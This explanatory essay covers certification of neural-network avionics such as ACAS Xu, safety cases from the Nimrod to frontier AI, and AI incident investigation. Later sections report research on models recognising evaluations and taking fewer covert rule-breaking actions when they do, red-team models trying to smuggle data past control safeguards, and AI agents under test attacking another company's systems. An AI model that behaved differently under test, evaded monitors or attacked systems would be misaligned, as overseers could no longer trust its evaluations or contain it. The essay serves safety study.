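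Each network has six layers of 50 nodes between its inputs and its scores. Each node multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. If the total is positive, the node passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. One network has 13,000 weights and 305 constants, and all 45 networks together have about 600,000 of these numbers. Training sets them, so no engineer chooses any of them individually.

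### The limits of coverage and traceability

The program that runs such a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and compares the total with zero. One simulated encounter will usually execute every statement and produce both outcomes of the comparison, so testers can meet even the strictest coverage requirement in DO-178C almost immediately. They would get the same coverage even if training had set the weights badly.

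Testers could instead require each of the 300 nodes to be on in one test and off in another. That might take only a few tests, but the advice depends on which nodes are on together, and 300 nodes have about 10^90 combinations.

Tracing requirements to a neural network is similarly difficult. A reviewer can trace the loop to a requirement to evaluate the network, but cannot identify the weights that implement "turn right if an intruder is close on the left", because thousands of weights contribute to that advice. Luettig and colleagues conclude that current standards do not apply directly to such components, partly because data specify their behaviour and partly because inspecting a model reveals little about how it works.

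ACAS Xu is an easier case than most because engineers can compare the network's answers with the table's. They had also tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a network passed that many without a failure, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 500,000 similar encounters. But Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

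### Searching for a counterexample

Formal verification can cover every point in a region at once. Katz and colleagues built a tool, Reluplex, that works as follows:

1. It represents the network as a set of linear equations, plus the rule that each node passes on its total or zero.
2. The engineer describes a region of inputs and the opposite of the desired behaviour. For example, the intruder is directly ahead, yet "clear of conflict" has the best score.
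3. The tool searches for numbers that satisfy all these conditions. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the desired behaviour holds for every input in the region.

Each node can be on or off, so checking every combination for all 300 would take far too long. Reluplex adjusts the nodes one at a time and splits the problem into two cases only when it gets stuck. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough for the equations to determine the rest.

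Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these seven:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
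| If an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice to turn weakly left, the advice is "clear" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |

They also proved the other three properties, each on one network. Overall, 130 of the 171 checks gave a proof, 36 gave a counterexample and 5 ran out of time. The first property alone took about four and a half days of computing.

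The 35 counterexamples to the second property led to no repairs. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue a turn when the intruder is already far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the check had in effect exposed a badly chosen requirement. The last counterexample was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

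Rounding errors could also make the proofs wrong. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the errors but acknowledged that this does not guarantee correct results.

### Collisions despite the proofs

None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid each other. For example, a network could satisfy the property that requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but alternate between left and right every second, so that the drone flies almost straight into the intruder.

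Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's movement together. They generously assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every collision state, in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier states could lead there.

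They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they had to run the networks on only a limited number of inputs. If a path led back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles), where the system starts giving advice, the rounded system could go from a safe start to a collision. They then made the grid finer until they found collisions that the original networks also allowed.

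This result concerns an early research prototype, and it shows that collisions are possible but not how often they would happen. Still, a system that can fail with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder needs further work before anyone relies on it. Bak and Tran also found that they could guarantee the rounded system's safety if they restricted the drone's speed more tightly, so narrower operating conditions can make a proof possible.

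### What verification tools can handle now

Verification tools have improved since 2017, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and that the competition had 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's aim as an objective comparison of speed and scalability. Newer tools can analyse much larger networks than ACAS Xu's, but mostly to answer narrow questions, such as whether a slight change to one image could alter the label the network gives it.

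Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, still consider that formal verification requires too much computation for the large networks in modern autonomous vehicles. Their examples include Reluplex, which dates from 2017, so this is weak evidence about the latest tools. But faster tools won't solve the problem of stating precisely what to prove about large networks that process images. ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few inequalities, but nobody can define "a runway in fog" that way using the brightness of a million pixels.

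Rounding the inputs has a similar limit. Five inputs with 100 values each give 10 billion cases, which a computer can run through whatever the size of the network, but even a tiny image gives far too many cases to check.

### The evidence regulators propose

Since tests of the code and proofs about the network leave such gaps, regulators want evidence about how developers produced the network and where they intend to use it. EASA has extended the usual sequence of specifying, building and checking a system with a second sequence for preparing data, training the model and checking what it learned. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review that also draws on interviews with experts, describes this and similar American work. For ACAS Xu, the main kinds of evidence would be:

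- **A defined operating domain.** The networks' training covered drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. A drone flying slower than 100 feet per second, about 59 knots, would be outside the domain, and the evidence would not apply to it.
- **Requirements on data.** The examples must represent the whole domain, including rare and dangerous encounters. Developers can generate as many as they like from the table, but if the table contains a mistake, the network will learn it.
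- **A documented learning process.** Developers record the data, the settings and the resulting behaviour well enough for someone else to repeat the training with acceptably similar results.
- **Tests of generalisation.** Developers test the network on examples that they kept out of training, to find out whether it has learned a pattern or only memorised answers.
- **Monitoring in service.** Operators watch for inputs that differ from the training data and for changes in the network's performance.

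Luettig and colleagues' lamp-recognition system shows one way to detect unfamiliar inputs. One network compresses and reconstructs a lamp's electrical measurements before another uses them to classify the lamp. The first network was trained only on familiar lamps, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unknown device, which the system can leave unclassified.

This evidence is useful, but an average can hide a dangerous cluster of errors. If a network agrees with the table on 99.99 per cent of test encounters, the disagreements could be scattered harmlessly or could all occur in high-speed, head-on encounters. Developers therefore need separate results for the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

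American researchers, with support from the FAA and NASA, have also proposed a more flexible approach called Overarching Properties. The applicant must argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the system carries it out under foreseeable conditions, and that any part of the system not needed for that behaviour does no unacceptable harm. The last point is especially hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can separate the weights that produce the intended behaviour from those that produce something extra.

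### What the rules leave out

None of this work has yet produced an established route to certification. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, published in May 2026, still calls the regulatory efforts fragmented and exploratory. They also differ in scope:

| Effort | Approach | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Objectives for developing trustworthy AI, which it tries first on less critical and less autonomous uses | Its concept paper covers the two lower of three levels of autonomy |
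| FAA | A roadmap, and work with individual applicants before it writes general guidance | It treats systems that keep learning in service separately and expects more oversight of them |
| ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE | A development process for systems with machine-learned parts | It starts with supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) in less critical uses |

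In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, for comment, as a step towards binding requirements. Luettig and colleagues had found that EASA's earlier concept paper set objectives without explaining in detail how to meet them.

The ACAS Xu application would probably be too critical for the joint standard's first version, because bad advice could contribute to a mid-air collision. The networks would suit that version in one way, since they were trained on a table of known answers and do not change after training.

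It makes sense to treat systems that keep learning in flight separately from fixed networks, because changing the weights creates a new program, just as correcting an error does, and the earlier tests no longer fully apply. Developers can still improve a fixed network from experience if they retrain it on the ground and assess the new version before installing it.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

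Engineers can also accept that a network may be wrong and limit the consequences. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller normally runs the system. A simple monitor checks its commands and hands control to a simple backup before the system becomes unsafe. Developers then need the strongest evidence only for the monitor and the backup.

Bansal and colleagues describe what such a guarantee requires. Every action the monitor approves must be safe. The system must start in a state where the backup has a safe action, and each such action must lead to another state where the backup has one. The monitor must operate only in the conditions it was designed for.

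The second condition determines when the monitor must intervene. Suppose a drone and an intruder approach head-on at 400 feet per second each. Turning at 3 degrees per second, the drone takes about seven seconds to move 500 feet sideways, during which the two aircraft close by about 5,500 feet. If the monitor intervenes when they are closer than that, its backup cannot prevent the collision. If it also allows for sensor errors, a slow response and an intruder that turns, it must intervene much earlier, and many of its interventions will be unnecessary.

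Bansal and colleagues try to reduce this drawback in cars. If the learned component's plan would break safety limits, their monitor sends those limits back to the component, which can then propose another plan. The monitor overrides the component only if the new plan is also unsafe. The monitor also uses some of the learned component's output, such as the position of lane markings. Designers usually forbid this because the monitor could then inherit the component's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee still holds under stated conditions, but a developer would have to show that a real car meets those conditions.

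### The two-channel bound

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) worked out how much a simple second channel can contribute to a safety claim. Suppose that the complex channel fails on a demand (an occasion when the system must act correctly) with probability *p*. Let *q* be the probability that the checker is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then:

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p × q

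If the network gives dangerous advice in 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, both fail in at most 1 in 10 million encounters. If a drone has one encounter every 100 flight hours, that comes to at most one failure in a billion hours, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

This avoids the problem that Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Whether a checker is perfect is fixed before any encounter begins, so it doesn't depend on how difficult the encounter is. The bound pessimistically assumes that an imperfect checker fails whenever the network does, so it doesn't require the two channels to fail independently.

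It also makes testing feasible. By the rule of three, demonstrating the network's failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters, while demonstrating the combined rate directly would take 30 million. Testing cannot measure the checker's figure in the same way. That figure is a judgement that about one in 1,000 checkers this simple and this carefully verified would contain an error that matters.

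The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The test encounters resemble those in service.
- "Perfect" covers the checker's requirements as well as its code. A checker that correctly implements the wrong separation distance is imperfect.
- Doubts about the two channels are unrelated. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one shared mistake, such as a wrong assumption about the altitude data, makes both channels fail every time, the overall probability of failure rises to about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the bound.
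- The backup works and has time to act.

The bound also does not cover false alarms. A checker that triggers an unnecessary turn could send the drone towards a third aircraft, so developers have to analyse that hazard separately.

### When no simple check exists

Checking a turn is fairly simple if the positions and speeds are correct, because the monitor needs only geometry. It is much harder to check whether a neural network has missed an aircraft in a camera image, because the monitor would need its own way of detecting the aircraft. If that takes another large neural network, nobody can justify the claim that its chance of being imperfect is only 1 in 1,000.

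A monitor can sometimes use a different sensor to perform an easier task. An earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on uses lidar and a conventional algorithm to detect whether an obstacle exists, without identifying it. It guarantees detection only of obstacles above a certain height, which increases with distance, so the car must also limit its speed. When the monitor finds an obstacle that the learned component has missed, its only response is to stop the car, which an aircraft in flight can't do. The monitor also couldn't correct an error about what an object is, such as mistaking a police officer directing traffic for an ordinary pedestrian.

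### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, an uncrewed YFQ-42A jet crashed shortly after take-off in California. The crash destroyed the jet but injured no one. General Atomics had built it as a candidate to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, classed the crash as a malfunction of an AI system.

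The later explanation does not support that label. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software after a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed in May. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design.

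The aircraft can also carry mission software, sometimes called an "AI pilot", which chooses manoeuvres and passes commands to the flight software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, the autopilot is separate from the mission software. These accounts neither mention nor rule out a learned component in the autopilot. On the public evidence, this was a flight-control software error, and nothing shows that machine learning played a part.

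An Air Force official told Defense One that the service prefers to accept such risks in testing rather than in operations (*General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, 2026). Accepting them in testing is easier to justify for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert than for an airliner. The crash also bears on the two-channel argument, because a monitor that overrode the AI pilot would probably still have needed the autopilot to fly the aircraft, so the same miscalculation could have made both channels fail.

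## Safety cases, from the Nimrod to general-purpose AI

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers are more likely to notice a flaw in a system if somebody has written out the argument for it and let others attack it. For example, they might notice that a monitor is a weak backup because it needs the same autopilot as the system it checks. DO-178C specifies which results developers have to demonstrate, whereas developers writing a safety case choose the evidence themselves and have to justify their choice. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and extended the requirement to military aircraft in 2002.

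### A small worked example

Suppose a company wants to run a delivery robot in a warehouse where people walk about. Its safety case might begin like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | In this warehouse, the robot stops before it reaches anyone in its path |
| First subclaim | Its scanner detects people at least 4 metres ahead |
| Second subclaim | It can stop from full speed before someone 4 metres ahead reaches it |
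| Argument | If both subclaims are true, the robot stops in time |
| Evidence | 3,000 trials in a test hall without a missed person, and measurements of the brakes |
| Recorded doubt | Everyone in the trials stood upright, and the scanner might miss someone kneeling at a low shelf |

The second subclaim needs a short calculation. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.3 metres in the 0.2 seconds it takes to react. It covers another 0.75 metres while braking for one second. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.9 metres in those 1.2 seconds. Together they cover just under 3 metres, which leaves a metre to spare.

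The first subclaim is harder to support. The trials show only that the scanner missed nobody in 3,000 attempts in a test hall, but the company needs to know how often it will miss people in the warehouse. Bloomfield and Rushby call the trial result the measured claim and the claim about the warehouse the useful claim, and they want the case to name the theory that connects them. Here the theory is the rule of three, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the scanner misses fewer than one person in 1,000, provided that the trials resemble conditions in the warehouse.

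The recorded doubt is a reason to think that condition may not hold, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater. The company has to refute it, change the robot, or accept the remaining doubt as a residual risk. Suppose the company runs 300 more trials with kneeling people and the scanner misses the person in 20 of them. The engineers then mount the scanner lower and repeat all the trials, because the earlier results came from a scanner at a different height.

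A second doubt is that someone could step out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead. The engineers make the robot slow to 0.5 metres per second near the ends of racks, so it can stop in about 1 metre. Someone could still step out closer than that, and whoever approves the robot has to decide whether a bump at that speed is acceptable.

### The Nimrod's hot pipe

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an inquiry that published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

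Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and collected in a bay that also contained a pipe carrying very hot air. The bay had no fire suppression system. The aircraft's makers had created the hazard in three stages. They fitted the first hot pipe in about 1969, added another duct in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling permanent in about 1989. These changes were dangerous in combination, as were those to the 737 MAX.

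The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases from 2001, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the hazard got through:

1. BAE Systems listed the aircraft's hazards. The fire risk from the hot pipe became Hazard H73.
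2. The company left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so the two figures overlap and do not add up to 70 per cent.
3. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.
4. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports.
5. The ministry's team dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

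The safety case listed the fire hazard, H73, from an early stage, although the case is often said to have missed it. The analysts failed to assess the hazard properly, and the people who approved their work did not check it. They also had a warning when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the case was finished.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is convincing, although the refuelling overflow became the most likely explanation only when new evidence emerged during his review. Knowing that fuel could leak into the bay, beside a pipe hot enough to ignite it, was reason enough for the engineers to insulate the pipe properly, stop using it or protect the bay against fire, even if they did not know how the fuel would get there.

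The review blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Those years were weak evidence about a design that had changed, as were the records of the Therac-20 and Ariane 4 software. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. As Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed.

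### Confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson used the Nimrod to support a more general objection, that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Haddon-Cave made much the same criticism, calling military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" that tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. He also warned that the diagrams engineers use to set out the argument, some of them yards long, can be falsely reassuring because they are so complex.

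The problem also occurs outside engineering. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank that revealed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. In a statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the Ministry of Defence's (MOD) acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The British military's safety case manual, the MAA's *MASSC*, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. An MOD procedure has a section on what to do if the safety case shows that the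 system is not safe enough.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Leveson about the danger, and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. But they think a stricter kind of safety case can counter them. Their version, Assurance 2.0, allows only five kinds of step in an argument, all of which appear in the robot example:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by stating what counts as a person in the robot's path.
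- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as detecting and stopping.
- **Calculation** derives a value from others, such as the stopping distance.
- **Evidence incorporation** states what a test measured.
- **Substitution** replaces one claim with another, such as a measured claim with a useful one.

In general, the subclaims must together guarantee the claim above them, which makes gaps in the reasoning visible. Every defeater must be refuted or accepted as a residual risk before the case is complete. A reviewer who has a doubt can read the old defeaters to see whether the developers have already considered it.

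The method also asks how much a piece of evidence E favours a claim C over its opposite. One of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby give is:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

For the robot, E is the result that the scanner missed nobody in 3,000 trials. Suppose the scanner misses either one person in 10,000, which is acceptable, or one in 500, which is not. The probability of a clean result is about 74 per cent for the good scanner and 0.25 per cent for the bad one, so the result is about 300 times as likely if the scanner is good, which is strong support. But the original trials provide no evidence about whether the scanner detects kneeling people, because none included any. A clean result was equally likely either way, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Someone looking only for supporting evidence might have counted those trials as support.

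This largely meets Leveson's objection. Assurance 2.0 even allows developers to start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, which is close to what she asked for. It still matters who raises the doubts and what happens to them. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not genuine or the team regarded it as a formality. They add that critics need independence, access to information and influence over the decision.

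The Nimrod shows the same limit. Its "Open" hazards were in effect unresolved defeaters, and a rule against approving a case with unresolved defeaters would have stopped the handover if anyone had read the reports. But the ministry's team later accepted H73 as tolerable, which would have formally satisfied the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby also require the conclusion to be so secure that no credible new information would change it. That is a useful standard, but the people applying it can consider only the information they can imagine.

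### Do safety cases work?

No experiment has settled this. In a review posted on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, Wilkinson objects that Leveson's paper does not show that safety cases fail and gives too much attention to the Nimrod. He says that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support her criticism of the use of safety cases in offshore oil and gas.

Wilkinson is right that one notorious failure cannot discredit a method. But an industry's accident record is also weak evidence that the method works. After Piper Alpha, Britain changed its offshore regulator and its rules, and companies altered their platforms. A fall in accidents could have come from any of these changes.

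According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, 2020), researchers would have to identify what people need from a safety case, explain how writing one is supposed to meet those needs, and measure whether it does. One feasible experiment would be to plant known hazards in a design and give it to two groups of reviewers, one with a safety case and one with the same evidence in ordinary reports. If the first group found no more of the hazards than the second, the safety case's structure would be adding little.

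The evidence comes mostly from experience and is mixed. Sujan (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and concluded that healthcare might do better to use safety cases to explain risks than to prove acceptable safety to a regulator. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, but notes that the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already found them too bureaucratic, reliant on outside consultants and superficially audited. The industry had these warnings while BAE Systems was working on the Nimrod, so knowing about the faults was not enough to prevent them.

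### Safety cases for AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can write, program and operate other software. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, proposed that developers write a safety case before deploying the most advanced ones. The developer would define the whole system and its setting, specify the outcomes it must prevent, and divide the system into parts. It would then assess the risk from each part and from their interactions. The paper groups the possible arguments into four kinds:

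| Argument | What the developer claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is not capable of causing the harm | It stops being true as models improve |
| Control | The safeguards around the model would prevent the harm | The safeguards must withstand attacks at least as good as the model's |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but will behave as intended | Good behaviour in tests may not continue in use |
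| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the model to be safe | The developer must first justify trusting the adviser |

Clymer and colleagues also suggested that regulators review a "risk case" written by people arguing that the system is dangerous. Their proposal goes further than Haddon-Cave's use of the term because it gives a separate team the job of finding faults.

In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) described what a safety case should contain: its scope, safety objectives, arguments and evidence. They thought safety cases could inform both companies' own decisions and government regulation, and discussed what still had to happen before the cases could do so substantially.

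Later papers have worked out particular arguments. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out one for the claim that a model is unable to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways a model could increase the risk, chooses test tasks that represent each of them, and argues from the model's results. The argument can fail if the tasks are unrepresentative or if the testers did not get the model's best performance.

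*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to smuggle out sensitive data. A red team builds models that deliberately try to do this in a copy of the working environment, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. To rely on the result, the company must argue that the red team was good enough, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate for real use is cautious.

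In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper on safety cases for training. Most earlier proposals concerned the decision to deploy a finished model, but a model that can use tools may cause harm while the company is still training or testing it. A safety case for training has to be ready before the model exists, so much of its evidence must come from earlier models and from the strength of the containment. Because the model changes during training, the company would also have to state in advance which results would make it stop training.

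### Who can carry out the eight steps?

Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps, from describing the environment to making the overall case, assume that engineers know what they are building and where it will operate. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know how its customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assign the first five steps to the companies that build applications. They consider the sixth and seventh difficult for any learned system, because nobody understands in detail how it works. This table applies their division to each step:

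| Step | What the model developer can do | What only the deployer can do | What lacks a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe its own training and testing systems | Describe the actual users, data and equipment | Describing every setting in which people might use the model |
| 2. System requirements | Set general rules for the model's behaviour | State what the product must achieve | |
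| 3. Hazard analysis | Study severe harms common to many uses | Find the hazards of its own product | Covering all uses of one model |
| 4. Safety requirements | Limit dangerous behaviour | Set tolerable failure rates and require backups | Converting a tolerable rate of harm into a limit for the model |
| 5. Validation | Check the requirements against representative uses | Check them against the actual use | Showing that no important hazard is missing |
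| 6. Specification | Describe the intended behaviour | Specify how the rest of the product uses the model | Specifying how the learned model produces its behaviour |
| 7. Verification | Run tests and red-team attacks | Test the whole product and add a monitor | Showing that untested behaviour also meets the specification |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue for stated properties of the model | Argue that the product is safe | Carrying claims about the model over to a new use |

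For example, when a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, the hospital and the developer each have information that the other needs for its part of the safety case. The hospital knows, but the developer doesn't, that a missing allergy could kill someone and that a doctor has two minutes to read each summary. The hospital cannot see how the developer trained the model and may not learn that an update has changed it.

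The division is different when the developer also runs the system. A company that trains an agent in its own data centre can describe the computers, permissions and network connections around it, so it can carry out the first five steps itself. It also has no customer to leave the hazard analysis to. This makes training a more natural subject for a safety case than a model that thousands of companies will use.

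For models with many uses, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest analysing representative applications instead of considering only the worst conceivable ones. Small risks also matter when a model is used heavily. If one reply in a million gave dangerous medical advice, a service producing a billion replies a day would give such advice 1,000 times daily.

Bloomfield and Rushby criticize the current evidence for the seventh step, arguing that random testing, red-teaming and similar methods give very low confidence. In 2024 they examined company and national safety frameworks and found no mention of monitors or independent backups. The frameworks relied instead on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They make a partial exception for Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier.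 But it explicitly covers only the first, fourth and seventh steps, and leaves out the three that they consider hardest.

### Does safety science already cover AI?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". They say that past disasters had familiar organisational causes, such as poor perception of risk, rushed work, suppressed bad news and responsibility pushed onto operators. They see the same symptoms in AI companies. Better tests will not make a company safer if it ignores failures because it wants to release a product.

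They also deny that surprising behaviour makes AI exceptional. On one Space Shuttle mission, a crack in a circuit made a diode act as a capacitor, and the control modules then interpreted the same sensors differently. Constant change is not a sufficient excuse either, since large internet companies keep complex, frequently updated services reliable. Their engineers agree in advance on how much failure is tolerable and delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. Managers can usually override the delay, but they must explain why.

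This is good evidence that AI companies could manage risk better with existing methods, but not that those methods are sufficient. An internet company can learn from a brief outage and restore the service, but some harms are irreversible. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether Leveson's STAMP model needs changes for systems that learn their behaviour from examples. They also reject the question of risk from hypothetical future AI, so their argument does not address some hazards that safety cases for advanced models are meant to cover.

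The opposite view is that these models undermine the evidence itself. An autopilot does not normally distinguish a test from a real flight, but a language model may. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

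Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how a model behaves. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when their written reasoning identified the situation as a test. The scenarios were artificial, so the results don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

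A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose a model behaves safely in 3,000 tests. If it cannot distinguish them from ordinary use, the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is one in 1,000, as for the robot's scanner. If it recognises 80 per cent of them and always behaves well when it does, only 600 tests provide evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to one in 200. If it recognises 99 per cent, only 30 tests provide such evidence, and the limit is one in ten. To calculate the limit, the developer has to know what percentage of tests the model recognises, which is hard to measure.

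Conventional software can have the same problem. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Measurements on the road had shown higher emissions. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that function deliberately, and an inspector with access to the program could have found it. A language model may acquire such behaviour through training without anyone intending it, and no inspector can yet rule it out by reading the model's weights.

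The claim that safety science already covers AI is therefore right about organisations and most of the first five steps, but too strong for the seventh. A safety case is still possible. "The model may have recognised the tests" is a defeater, and developers can respond by making tests more realistic, comparing test results with records from actual use, or relying on safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves. Korbak and colleagues' control argument takes the last approach by having a red team deliberately make its models attack. An argument from trustworthiness depends much more on solving the problem of test recognition.

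### Investigating an AI incident

Safety cases also need correcting after things go wrong, which requires reliable investigations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published its report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. These investigations can be compared with the standard in ICAO's Annex 13, the rules for air accident investigations.

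| | Air accident inquiry | Outside reports on the July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Investigators have a right to the wreckage, recorders and other relevant material | The organisations had no legal power to demand evidence and depended on cooperation |
| Independence | A state authority controls the inquiry, and the manufacturer may assist | Outside organisations did the work, but METR also evaluates OpenAI's models and needs its cooperation |
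| Publication | The state should publish a final report within a year if possible, and authorities that receive recommendations must respond | The reports appeared about six weeks after the attack, but no comparable rule required them or a response |

The outside reports appeared far sooner than most air accident reports do, and early publication helps other developers that may have the same weakness. But METR described its investigation as brief and focused on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The inquiries into Überlingen and the Nimrod also examined staffing, management and regulation. An equivalent AI inquiry would cover who approved the test, what hazards they had considered and whether anyone had raised concerns.

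An inquiry can be independent without legal powers. The Nimrod inquiry had no such powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and used some of the ministry's staff, yet it severely criticised the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and singled out ten individuals. Singling out individuals departs from Annex 13's separation of safety investigation from blame. However, the inquiry had government backing, and a private organisation that depends on a company's goodwill has less protection if its findings are unwelcome.

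Outside audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, could find problems before an incident. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable.

Neither measure settles how closely auditors will look. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was actually happening, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, and its safety case was still flawed. A useful audit requirement would make auditors read the underlying evidence, talk to the engineers who run the system, and report every hazard the developer has left unresolved.
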